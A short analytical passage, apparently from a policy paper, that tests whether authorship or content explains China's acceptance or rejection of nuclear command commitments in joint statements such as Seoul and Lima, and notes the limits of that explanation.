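A combination of authorship and content fits the record best. On this reading, China stays out of texts that the United States leads and avoids broad commitments on nuclear command whoever writes them, but it accepts general language from other authors and a narrow nuclear commitment it helped draft. Every row of the table fits this reading except perhaps A Coruña, where the United States did not sign and the presence of a nuclear clause is unconfirmed. The fit gives the explanation only limited support, because two conditions chosen after the events can match nine cases fairly easily, and no one in the Chinese government has confirmed either condition for Seoul.

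The record also lacks the two cases that would clearly separate the conditions. China has never had to respond to the narrow Lima sentence in a text led by the United States or its allies. If it declined, authorship would matter even for a commitment Xi had already made. China has also never had to respond to the broad promise of the Seoul clause in a joint statement with Washington. If it accepted, the clause's wording could hardly have been the main obstacle in Seoul.
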